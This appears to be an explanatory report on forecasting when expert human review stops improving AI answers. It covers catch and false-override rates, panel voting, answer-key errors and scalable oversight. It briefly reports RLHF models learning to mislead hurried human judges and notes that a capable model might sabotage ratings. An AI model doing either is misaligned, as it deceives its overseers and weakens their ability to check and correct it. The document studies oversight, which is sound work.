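# Forecasting when expert review stops improving on AI answers, domain by domain

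## What it means for an expert reviewer to stop adding accuracy

In expert review of AI, a qualified person checks an AI system's output before anyone relies on it. For example, a physician might check a suggested diagnosis, a lawyer a draft clause, or a programmer a patch. The practice assumes that the reviewer will catch the system's mistakes. For most of the history of AI there was little reason to doubt this, but language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give some reason. *The oversight paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) reports that on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, PhD experts answer roughly 65% correctly and the leading model of 2026 roughly 94%.

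An expert who is right 65% of the time may still have something to add to a model that is right 94% of the time, because the expert may know some of the answers the model gets wrong.

### What developers need experts for

Developers use human judgement long before a product reaches a clinic or a court. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those marks, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This process optimises for approval, so it makes the model more accurate only to the extent that raters approve of accurate answers.

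Developers also need experts to find out how good a model is. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test OpenAI built from real work in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks and their own finished work. Other professionals then ranked that work against a model's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time.

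People also check individual outputs before they take effect, which is the use most people picture. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on a specific patient. AI systems now do a good deal of rating and checking, but people supply the labels and rules behind those systems. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement".

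If a model is more accurate than the people whose judgments determine its reward in training, it can earn more reward by persuading them than by being right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect under a standard RLHF set-up. People had a few minutes (three to ten, for example) to judge answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. RLHF made the model better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which the judges accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. The models are old now and the judges were in a hurry, so nobody should apply those percentages to a cardiologist reviewing a 2026 model, although the incentive is the same.

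A benchmark answer key written by weaker experts marks some right answers wrong, so a model can lose points by improving. If the experts disagree widely, a benchmark built on their ratings measures agreement with whichever experts the developer hired. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback (2026)* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.087 for experts who rated mental-health answers on one factor, which means that roughly 9% of the variation in ratings came from the answers themselves. The study attributes the rest to each expert using a different framework.

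A check before use fails more quietly. The expert overrules answers that were right, or stops reading closely and approves everything.

### Three accuracies and two dates

Three measures of accuracy use the same fixed set of questions with known answers. *Model-alone accuracy*, or *a*, is the share the model answers correctly without human involvement. *Expert-alone accuracy*, or *h*, is the share a qualified expert answers correctly without AI help. *Reviewed accuracy* is the share of answers that are correct after an expert has checked the model's answers and changed some of them.

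The *parity date* is the date when *a* equals *h*. The *zero-gain date* is the date after which reviewed accuracy is no higher than *a*. These dates can differ, as the following invented test of ten questions shows.

| Question | Model alone | Expert alone | After a cautious review | After an eager review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | right | right | right | right |
| 7 | right | wrong | right | wrong (expert changed it) |
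| 8 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 9 | wrong | right | right (expert changed it) | right (expert changed it) |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Correct | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The expert is less accurate than the model, so the parity date has passed. The cautious review still raises the score from 80% to 90%, because the expert corrects question 9 and leaves the model's answers to questions 7 and 8 unchanged. The eager review also corrects question 9 but replaces the right answer to question 7 with a wrong one, so the score stays at 80%. An expert who replaced every answer with their own would lower the score to 70%.

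On question 9, the expert is right and the model is wrong. Researchers call the share of all questions like this the *opportunity*, which here is one in ten. A reviewer who only chooses between the model's answer and their own can improve on the model's accuracy by at most that share.

A little arithmetic shows why some opportunity usually survives the parity date. The questions that both get right cancel out of the difference between the two accuracies, which leaves

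*a* − *h* = (share where only the model is right) − (share where only the expert is right).

When the expert and the model are equally accurate, the share of questions that only the expert gets right equals the share that only the model gets right. Both shares are zero only if the two fail on exactly the same questions. Otherwise, the expert could still correct some of the model's errors, but review adds accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils.

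The zero-gain date can also come before the model matches the expert's accuracy. An expert who outscores the model but approves every answer unread adds nothing. The World Economic Forum essay cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots erred around 55% of the time, even though they had the information they needed to catch a fault. The zero-gain date therefore depends on how the review is done as much as on what the reviewer knows, and it changes with the instructions, the time allowed and the reviewer.

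Real data look much like the invented table. Shi and colleagues collected answers to 3,957 safety-related questions. Committees of three people scored 62.5% and Anthropic's Sonnet model scored 65.3%. Only the committees were right on 12.7% of the questions and only the model on 15.5%, so always choosing the right source would have scored 78.0%. The team tried 260 configurations of *routing*, deciding question by question whether to use the human answer or the model's. Even with the best rule for each configuration picked in hindsight, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

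Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had more success with a narrower task, checking whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. Their AI checker scored 87.7% on 1,918 sentences, and the majority vote of human raters scored 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, the AI scored 60.5% and the raters 71.3%. Giving only those sentences to the raters increased the overall score to 89.3%, a gain of 1.6 points, even though the raters were less accurate than the AI overall.

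Both teams recruited crowd workers, not experts, and in these comparisons the people answered on their own instead of editing the model's answers. The results therefore show that human and model errors differ enough to leave room for people to improve on the model's answers, but not that a physician or an engineer who reads one of those answers would find the errors in it. People also improve with practice, so a forecast that assumes only the model improves will put the parity date too early. Individual raters in the Gemini study went from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first wave of the experiment and a later one, as the pool gained practice.

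### Answering, judging and writing the criteria

People use "expert review" for three jobs: answering a question unaided, judging an answer that someone else supplies, and writing the criteria that other people or AI systems use to judge answers. Expert-alone accuracy measures only the answering, and reviewed accuracy mostly measures the judging. Neither measures how good the criteria are.

Experts can judge some answers they couldn't have produced, as when a mathematician follows a proof they would never have found. They can also stop judging a model's answers reliably while they are still able to answer the questions themselves. When Shi and colleagues showed raters a shortlist of the model's candidate answers, committee accuracy on the questions the model got wrong was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for committees that worked without the list. This comparison between conditions was not a clean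 causal test, but it suggests that some people who would have found the right answer alone missed it after seeing a plausible wrong one.

Go shows that people can still know the criteria for success after losing the ability to produce the best answers or reliably recognise them. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, observes that the program AlphaGo Zero plays better moves than top human players, and probably plays moves they could not reliably recognise as good. But everyone still knows what winning is, and a simple algorithm can check it. Medical advice has no such final score, so somebody has to write down what a good answer contains.

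For a while, people looked clearly better than models at writing the criteria for judging answers. In March, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, asked AI judges to pick the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs, using rubrics, which are short lists of yes-or-no checks. The judges were about 27 points more accurate with rubrics written by people than with rubrics the models wrote for themselves. By June, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, had cut the gap on the same test from 24.1 points to 0.3 by learning rubrics from a large set of preferred and rejected answers. Human rubrics still led on safety questions, by 92.5% to 83.8%, but these make up only 7% of the test, or about 80 pairs, so the lead amounts to some seven pairs. Given these results, it would be rash to assume that writing criteria will always require experts.

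Some firms now build AI judges from experts' reasoning. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of them, Forum AI, interviews specialists, turns their reasoning into written standards and has AI judges apply them. In a trial on news answers, the AI judge came close to the experts' consensus on neutrality, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Forum AI sells this kind of evaluation, so a rival's replication would be stronger evidence than its own figures.

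### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

*Scalable oversight* is the name for methods that let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) originally used the term more narrowly, for cases where a designer can check a system's work but it is impractical to do so often. Its example was an office-cleaning robot that should throw out stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones. The robot could find out what to keep by asking people whether they had lost anything, but it could not ask every time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used the term for cases where the supervisor may be unable to determine the right answer, however much time and effort they spend. Proposed methods include AI critics that point out flaws,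 and debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight", since "scalable" can also mean covering a very large number of outputs.

In 2021, Cotra proposed *sandwiching* to address the problem of testing such a method when nobody can check the result. Researchers pick a task on which the model knows more than one group of people and less than another. The less capable group must then get expert-quality work out of the model without the experts' help. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot code have to train a coding model as well as software engineers could. In Bowman and colleagues' version, the experts take part only at the end, when they grade the non-experts' results.

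Bowman and colleagues also ran a small trial, using existing answer keys instead of experts. Participants questioned an unreliable chat assistant about exam questions and about stories they had no time to read in full. They beat the assistant alone by about 10 points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The team excluded one participant from each task for being too good. On the exam questions, that person scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the others, and beat the model. With such people included, the model would no longer have outperformed its supervisors. The opposite problem arises as models improve, because a full sandwiching experiment is possible in a domain only while its experts still outperform the model.

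### What accuracy does not settle

A reviewer who no longer adds accuracy may still be worth keeping, because people want review for other reasons too, including accountability. When a decision harms somebody, someone should have to answer for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* says this requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it. Goldfarb and colleagues add that a developer cannot credibly grade its own product, for the same reason that a company cannot audit its own accounts. A more accurate model doesn't solve that problem, because its developer is no more independent than before.

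Consent is another reason to keep an expert reviewer who no longer adds accuracy. If a patient agrees to surgery on the understanding that a surgeon has looked at the scan, having a better model read the scan does not meet that condition.

Deciding what people value is harder to separate from accuracy. Jain and colleagues argue that humans are, by definition, more accurate on questions about human preferences. A good enough model might be able to predict what any committee would say, but its predictions would still be right or wrong according to what the people think, and predicting their agreement would not obtain it. Jain and colleagues also want to keep people involved because a capable model might deliberately sabotage the ratings it gives. A high average score on ordinary test questions offers little protection against that.

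These purposes can also conflict with the evidence on accuracy. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to prevent it. An expert who must sign off on answers they can no longer improve is close to that position. The law may still require such oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point (2026)* stresses that the human must be able to override the output, not just be present. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, the duty applies from 2 December 2027. An employer who screens applicants with a high-risk system will then need someone with the power to overrule it, whether or not that makes the decisions more accurate.

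## Measuring what a review adds

A reviewer who can overrule a model can correct its mistakes but also spoil its right answers. The *catch rate*, *c*, is the share of the model's wrong answers that a review replaces with right ones. The *false-override rate*, *f*, is the share of the model's right answers that a review replaces with wrong ones. These two rates and the model's accuracy without review, *a*, determine exactly how much a review adds to accuracy.

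### The break-even formula

The model gets a share 1 − *a* of the questions wrong, and the reviewer rescues a fraction *c* of those. It gets a share *a* right, and the reviewer ruins a fraction *f* of those. So

gain from review = (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*.

The gain is positive only if *c*/*f* exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*), the odds that the model is right. A 90% accurate model gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so its reviewer has nine chances to introduce an error for every chance to fix one. The catch rate must therefore be more than nine times the false-override rate.

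| Model-alone accuracy | *c* must exceed *f* by a factor of | Highest affordable *f* if *c* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 16.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) derives the same formula for systems in which one language-model call revises another's output, and points out that a reviewer can catch at most 100% of the errors. Once a model is 95% accurate, a reviewer who spoils more than one right answer in 19 therefore does net harm, even if they catch every mistake. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same effect in models that revise their own answers.

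Few studies measure both rates for human experts. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, comes close. The researchers planted errors in the judge's output and asked experts how far they agreed with it. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, a ratio of 4.4. If every flag had led to a change, and every change to a planted error had been right, the review would have helped only while the AI was less than about 81% accurate. The experts also caught 55% of errors that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off, so review may catch fewer errors if better models make subtler mistakes. Flags often did not lead experts to change their own ratings, which they revised in 21% of the cases where the AI was wrong and 17% of those where it was right.

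Both rates depend on the combination of reviewer, model and questions. Reitich gave 500 arithmetic problems to two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, then showed each model the other's worked solutions. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right ones to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed only 10 of its 173 right ones, which raised its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%.

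A forecaster should therefore be wary of measuring *c* and *f* on this year's model and holding them fixed as *a* rises. The errors that remain after a year of progress are not a random sample of the old ones. If they are also harder for experts to spot, *c* falls as *a* rises, and the zero-gain date comes sooner than forecast.

A forecaster also cannot recover the two rates from published before-and-after scores. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, which Reitich cites as an example, GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems and went from 191 right to 183. It may have corrected none of its nine errors and spoiled eight right answers, or corrected all nine and spoiled 17. The totals fit any catch rate from zero to 100%. The difference would matter a great deal with a human reviewer, because someone who finds every error but changes too many right answers might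 do well with better instructions, while someone who finds no errors cannot improve the score.

### Opportunity, risk and the perfect router

Shi and colleagues call the reverse of the opportunity the *risk*. It is the share of all questions on which the model is right and the human is wrong. Their results for three-person committees and Anthropic's Sonnet model cover all four combinations of right and wrong answers.

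| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

A perfect router picks a correct answer whenever either source gives one, so it fails only on the 22.0% of questions that both sources get wrong. Shi and colleagues show that its gain over the better source always equals the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

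Opportunity and risk are equal at parity, but both can still be large. In the table, exactly one source is right on 28.2% of the questions. If the committees and the model were equally accurate and still differed on that many, opportunity and risk would each be 14.1%, and a perfect router would beat both sources by 14.1 points. For a given amount of disagreement, a perfect router's gain over the better source is largest at parity, even though the parity date may look like the time to dismiss the experts.

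Shared errors reduce the opportunity. If the committees' errors had been independent of the model's, the committees would have been right on 62.5% of the questions the model got wrong, for an opportunity of 21.7%. The actual opportunity is nine points lower because people and model tended to fail on the same questions. Both were wrong on 22.0% of the questions (the bottom row of possibilities), compared with the 13.0% that independence would predict. This nine-point excess is the covariance of the two sets of errors, and each point of it lowers both the opportunity and the risk by one point.

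Opportunity can also overstate what a review adds. On yes-or-no questions, a person who tosses a coin is right on half of the model's errors. Against a 90% accurate model, that is an opportunity of five percentage points, but nobody can use any of it because nothing shows which tosses are right.

### When an expert's answer should outweigh the model's

A real router cannot tell which answer is right, but it may have data on how often each source is right. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 which rule makes the best use of these accuracies for yes-or-no questions. As set out in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013), each source votes with a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its accuracy, and the side with the greater total weight wins. The rule assumes that the accuracies are known, that yes and no are equally likely to be right, and that the sources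 err independently. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which are easier to work with.

An expert who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1 of being right, and a model that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. When they disagree, the odds favour the model by 9 to 4, so the best policy is to keep the model's answer. When they agree, the answer also stays the same. Review therefore never changes an answer, and accuracy stays at 90%. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives the general result that, for two sources with accuracies *p*₁ > *p*₂ > 0.5, the best rule has accuracy *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) = *p*₁.

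So a single 80% expert whose answers all carry the same weight stops adding accuracy when the model reaches 80%. In this special case, the zero-gain date is the parity date. When the model reaches 90%, the expert is still right and the model wrong on 8% of all questions, which is the expert's opportunity. But a rule based only on the two accuracies can't distinguish these questions from the 18% on which the expert is wrong and the model is right.

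If two experts are each 80% accurate, err independently and give the same answer, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94.1%. They should overrule any model less accurate than that.

| 80% experts who must all disagree with the model | Combined odds | Stop adding when the model reaches | Result with a 90% model | Result with a 95% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 to 1 | 80.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
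| Two | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| Three | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 94.4% | 96.8% |

The 92.8% in the table comes from the break-even formula. Two independent experts who are each 80% accurate are both right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so if the model is overruled only when both disagree with it, *c* is 64% and *f* is 4%. The gain is 0.10 × 0.64 − 0.90 × 0.04, or 2.8 points. The second expert needs to review only the questions where the first disagrees with the model, which are 26% of the total.

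Each extra expert multiplies the panel's odds of being right by four, so a panel needs roughly one more member each time the model's error rate falls by three-quarters. That would be manageable if experts erred independently, but they have usually read the same textbooks and so may make the same mistakes. If the two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.1 with each other and none with the model's, the gain over the 90% model drops from 2.8 points to 1.5. The gain disappears at a correlation of about 0.22.

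A panel similarly adds less when its experts share the model's errors. Suppose each expert still scores 80% overall but gets only half of the model's errors right. Even if the experts err independently of each other among the questions the model gets right, and among those it gets wrong, they are both right on 25% of the model's errors and both wrong on 2.8% of its right answers. The ratio of nine is exactly the break-even point for a model that is 90% accurate, so the panel adds nothing. In this example, the error correlation between each expert and the model is 0.25. Shi and colleagues measured 0.41 between their human committees and the models, although on different tasks and with crowd workers.

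People also judge more like each other than like machines. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people and several image classifiers sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. The researchers estimated a correlation of about 0.7 between two people and about 0.4 between a person and a classifier. These correlations are for underlying confidence in each label rather than for right and wrong answers, so they can't be used directly in the arithmetic above. They suggest that a second or third expert will usually add less than the table shows.

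A single expert can improve on the model's answers by overruling it only when they feel sure. Suppose the 80% expert is 95% accurate on the half of the questions where they feel sure and 65% accurate on the rest. When they feel sure, their odds of being right are 19 to 1, so they should overrule the 90% model. If their errors are independent of the model's and the model does equally well on both halves, this raises accuracy to 92.5%, which is nearly as much as a second expert would add.

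There is some evidence that real experts can do this. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) combined the judgements of 171 neuroscience experts with those of Llama 2 models that were better than the experts at telling real study results from altered ones. Adding a human improved every team of models when the method for combining judgements used confidence on each item, but not reliably when it ignored confidence. However, Llama 2 is several generations old, and the researchers avoided the strongest models available to them because people might have little to add to a far better model.

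### When nobody knows how good the reviewer is

In practice, the accuracies in these calculations come from samples, often small ones. An expert who gets 40 of 50 trial questions right has a measured accuracy of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 69% to 91%, or odds from about 2 to 1 to about 10 to 1. Someone combining this expert with a 90% accurate model would ignore the expert at the lower figure and follow them at the upper one. Berend and Kontorovich note that no single rule is best across all the accuracies the sources might have. Using raw scores in the formula can also give absurd results, because an expert who gets ten out of ten in a trial receives infinite weight and overrules everyone else.

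Calibrated confidence alone does not solve the problem. A source is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% chance of being right. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that if a rule for combining yes-or-no judgements from several calibrated sources is guaranteed to do no worse than the least accurate source, it must essentially always defer to the same source, except that it may switch when another is completely certain. This result does not apply to the expert who was worth following when sure, but only because that example assumed independent errors. A forecaster who counts on such a gain has to measure how human and model errors are correlated.

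Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a decision-maker who is unsure about a partner's quality. In their basic model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown number, such as the effect of an experimental treatment, with some error. The person knows how accurate their own estimates are. They also know how the AI's estimates compare with theirs, since they can easily ask the AI for more forecasts. They do not know how closely the AI's estimates track the truth, since finding out would require running the experiments. So the person considers a range of possibilities and looks for a rule that does at least as well as ignoring the AI in all of them and better in at least one.

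A person who knew the quality of the AI's estimate could easily use it to improve their own. They could take the part of the AI's estimate that their own does not already predict, multiply it by a suitable number and add the result to their own estimate. Any useful information in that part would reduce the error. But a person who is unsure of the AI's quality does not know how large the multiplier should be, or even whether it should be positive.

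Byun and Wilder prove that a safe positive multiplier exists if the AI tracks the truth to at least some minimum degree and the two sets of errors are not positively correlated. If the errors may be positively correlated, a safe gain exists only when

γ < δ × (the share of the variance in the person's estimates that is error).

Here γ is the largest covariance the person considers possible between the two sets of errors, and δ is the smallest covariance they consider possible between the AI's estimates and the truth. A person whose own estimates contain little error can therefore tolerate very little shared error. If γ is positive, the case for using the AI depends largely on the person being bad at the task, which Byun and Wilder describe as a movement towards automation.

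They then measured the correlation between the errors of people and of GPT-5 models. It was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.22 on forecasts of the results of 43 social-science survey experiments. Of the prompts meant to make the model think differently from people, only contrarian instructions produced a negative correlation, and only on the survey forecasts (−0.34). Even then, the combined forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.00490, compared with 0.00524 for the best use of the human forecasts alone. The ForecastBench correlation probably understates how much expert review can add in other domains, because an unforeseeable event makes every forecast wrong in the same direction, whereas an expert can find errors in a proof.

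Expert review reverses the roles, with the model supplying the starting answer and the expert as the partner of uncertain quality. The same condition applies because the algebra does not depend on which of the two is human. A safe gain from consulting the expert therefore requires shared error to be small relative to the error in the model's estimates. As the model improves, the error correlation that a safe rule can tolerate shrinks towards zero. An organisation that has not measured its experts could therefore lose any guaranteed benefit from review well before review stops helping.

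Some of the theorem's assumptions fit expert review badly. A person who can question an AI at will can easily compare the two sources many times, which is hard when each comparison takes an hour of a specialist's time. The theorem also assumes that the AI's estimate doesn't depend on what the person does with it, but an expert who reads a model's answer before forming a view may adopt its mistakes. The theorem concerns guarantees, so a review that fails the condition may still help on average.

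### Testing whether experts know something the model does not

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test of whether experts use information that an algorithm lacks. It requires no theory of how the experts reach their judgements, and works as follows:

1. For each past case, record the information the algorithm had, the expert's judgement and the eventual outcome.
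2. Pair up cases in which the algorithm had identical information, or as nearly identical as possible.
3. Score the expert's judgements across all the pairs, for example by counting the errors.
4. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two judgements, so that each case receives the judgement meant for the other. Then score the result.
5. Repeat the coin tosses many times and see how often the shuffled judgements score as well as the real ones.

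If the expert used only the information the algorithm had, any difference between their judgements of two cases that look identical to the algorithm is noise, and swapping those judgements doesn't change their score on average. If the real judgements nearly always score better than the swapped ones, the expert must have used other information. This is a test of *conditional independence*, which means that the expert's judgement is unrelated to the outcome among cases that look the same to the algorithm.

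Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Physicians had to decide whether to admit or discharge each patient, a decision for which the Glasgow-Blatchford score is a standard aid. It rates risk from nine characteristics, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The team treated admission as the right decision for patients who needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or were discharged and then readmitted within 30 days.

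By this standard the physicians were right 55% of the time. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% turned out to need admission. A rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 was right 60% of the time, and a threshold of 7 raised that to 79%. But the higher threshold missed 27% of the patients who needed admission, while the physicians missed only about 1%. Overall accuracy counts an unnecessary admission as equal to sending home someone who is bleeding dangerously, whereas the physicians plainly treated the second error as worse.

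The physicians passed the test even though the score-based rules were more accurate. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine characteristics, swapping the physicians' decisions would have made them worse in 42 pairs, better in two, and no different in the rest. If the physicians had no information beyond those characteristics, fewer than one in a thousand random shuffles would produce a split this uneven. Alur and colleagues mention blood-thinning medication, which a physician might ask about but the score leaves out. With only 100 pairs, the split was five to one and the p-value was 0.061, so a smaller study could easily have missed the physicians' contribution.

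A language model reads free text, so two cases will almost never be identical, and Alur and colleagues warn that their procedure works poorly on inputs with many dimensions. They also point out that researchers can match cases on the algorithm's prediction instead. For a language model, that could mean pairing questions it gave the same answer to with the same confidence. The test would then show whether the experts' judgements help separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

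Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for *complementarity*, in which human and AI judgements together are more accurate than either alone. Given enough questions, the expert with 80% accuracy reviewing the model with 90% accuracy would pass. The model has a 97% chance of being right when that expert agrees with it and a 69% chance when the expert disagrees. The expert's answer is therefore informative, but the model is still too likely to be right to justify overruling it. The disagreement is useful only if someone can then examine the question further, such as by asking another expert.

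A follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), shows one way to use the information once a test has found it. The method groups cases that no algorithm in a given class can distinguish, then fits a simple regression of the outcomes on the expert's predictions within each group. Its predictions have a squared error at least as low as that of any algorithm in the class. But as with the 80% expert, a better probability does not always change a yes-or-no decision.

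The test is harder to interpret when experts act on their judgements. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) applied a version of it to college advisers at Georgia State University, who could log 20 kinds of intervention after meeting a student. Among students who would look alike to an algorithm, five of the 20 were related to later progress or grades (p < 0.05). The advisers' notes mentioned things such as money troubles and career goals. But good advice is meant to change how a student does, and Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone cannot establish that advisers used expertise in choosing which students got which intervention. The same problem arises in medicine when a physician's choice of treatment affects the outcome that researchers use to score the decision.

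### A checklist for collecting the data

A team that wants to estimate the opportunity, the catch rate and the false-override rate in a real domain should settle five things before the first expert answers a question.

- **Use the same questions throughout.** Experts and model should answer the same items, and one scoring rule should apply before and after review. The team should keep results for each question, not only totals, and the same number of people should answer under each condition. Shi and colleagues found that leftover data had given their unassisted group about 7.3 answers per question on one dataset, against roughly 3.2 for the assisted groups. Larger committees vote more accurately, and the imbalance was enough to reverse the apparent effect of assistance.

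- **Collect a blind answer first.** The expert should commit to an answer before seeing the model's, then review the model's answer and give a final one. The blind answers yield expert-alone accuracy, opportunity and error correlation, while the final answers yield *c* and *f*. Seeing one's own answer first may change the review, so a separate group should review in the ordinary way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends recording judgements in this order when people review AI decisions about software, and planting known faults to measure how many they catch. The planted faults need to be as subtle as the model's real ones, given how much the experts in *EduPanel* missed when errors were small.

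- **Ask for confidence on every answer.** A choice of low, medium or high is enough to be useful. On the most distorted photographs, Steyvers and colleagues raised the accuracy of human–machine pairs from 63.6% to 68.6% by adding such ratings to a combination that had used only the chosen labels.

- **Plan the sample around the model's errors.** A 99% accurate model gets about ten of 1,000 questions wrong. If a reviewer catches five of them, the 95% confidence interval for *c* runs from about 24% to 76%. On the other 990 questions, five false overrides would be enough to cancel the gain. The team can include extra questions that the model is known to get wrong and correct for the changed mix afterwards, but reviewers who notice that errors are common may look harder than they would at work.

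- **Decide who counts as an expert before seeing any scores.** *Builder, Defender, Breaker* requires that a reviewer can perform the task unaided, which is a reasonable minimum. The team should also report qualifications, time limits and permitted tools, and whether "the expert" is one person or the majority of a panel. Most of the instructions that Shi and colleagues checked did not state whether raters could search the web, and nobody knows how many did. An expert who looks up the answer with a chatbot is no longer working without AI help.

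## Choosing an answer key that does not depend on the experts being tested

Calculating a catch rate or a false-override rate requires knowing which answers are right. Researchers rely on an *answer key*, a set of reference answers against which they score both experts and models. In most domains experts write the key, which makes the test circular, because a model loses a mark when it is right and the key is wrong. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) point out in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* that in benchmarks, a model's accuracy is routinely confused with its agreement with human labels.

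### What a 5% error rate in the key does

Suppose experts write a key for 100 questions and get five of them wrong. A perfect model then scores 95%. An expert under test who learned from the same textbooks as the people who wrote the key might get ten questions wrong but give the same wrong answer as the key on five of them, and so also score 95%.

| | True accuracy | Score by the key |
|---|---|---|
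| Perfect model | 100% | 95% |
| Expert | 90% | 95% |
| Perfect model after the expert's review | 95% | 100% |

In the last row, the expert changes only the five answers where their mistake matches the error in the key. The review makes five right answers wrong, but scored against the key, it has a catch rate of 100% and no false overrides.

Using this key shifts both dates. The model matches the expert's true accuracy when it reaches 90%, but if it doesn't share the key's mistakes, it won't match the expert's measured score of 95% until it is perfect. The zero-gain date never arrives, because review appears to add five points even to a model that makes no errors.

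If the five errors were typing slips that neither the expert nor the model shared, both would lose about a twentieth of their score. Their scores would still match when they were equally accurate, so the dates would not change. But nobody would score 100%, and a forecaster might mistake this limit in the key for a limit in the model's ability. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that scores often level off at around 90–95%, and provides rechecked versions of fifteen benchmarks on which a model can score 100%.

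An answer key can also contain the same errors the model makes, which makes the measured parity date too early. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, and found that larger models reproduced systematic labeling errors more than smaller ones.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for correcting a score when the graders make mistakes. If θ is true accuracy, *s* the share of right answers that the graders mark right, and α the share of wrong answers that they mark right, then

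score = *s*θ + α(1 − θ), so θ = (score − α)/(*s* − α).

For the expert in the example, *s* is 100% and α is 50%, so the correction turns the score of 95% back into 90%. For the perfect model, *s* is 95%, so the correction needs separate rates for the expert and the model. Estimating these rates requires a sample of questions with answers from a more trustworthy source.

Key errors matter more as models improve. If a model is 99% accurate and errs independently of the key, the key marks about 5.9% of its answers wrong, but roughly 84% of those answers are actually right. A catch rate based on those answers would mostly measure how often the expert repeats the key's mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found a similar problem on a hard image-recognition benchmark, where 42% to 48% of the five best models' errors fell on images that checkers had flagged as mislabeled.

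Rechecking the answer key only on questions the model got "wrong" can only raise the model's score. A fairer recheck covers every question where the answers from the model, the expert and the key differ, without telling the adjudicators who gave which answer. It will still miss mistakes that all three share.

### Manheim's argument from chess

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines someone in 1970 trying to measure the progress of chess programs. The best program, Mac Hack VI, won some tournaments but could not compete with grandmasters. Grandmasters could have graded the programs' moves, and for decades their grades would have ranked the programs roughly correctly. This would have stopped working by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters play aren't always the ones that win. A decade later, every engine was better than the best humans, and human grades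 would have been meaningless.

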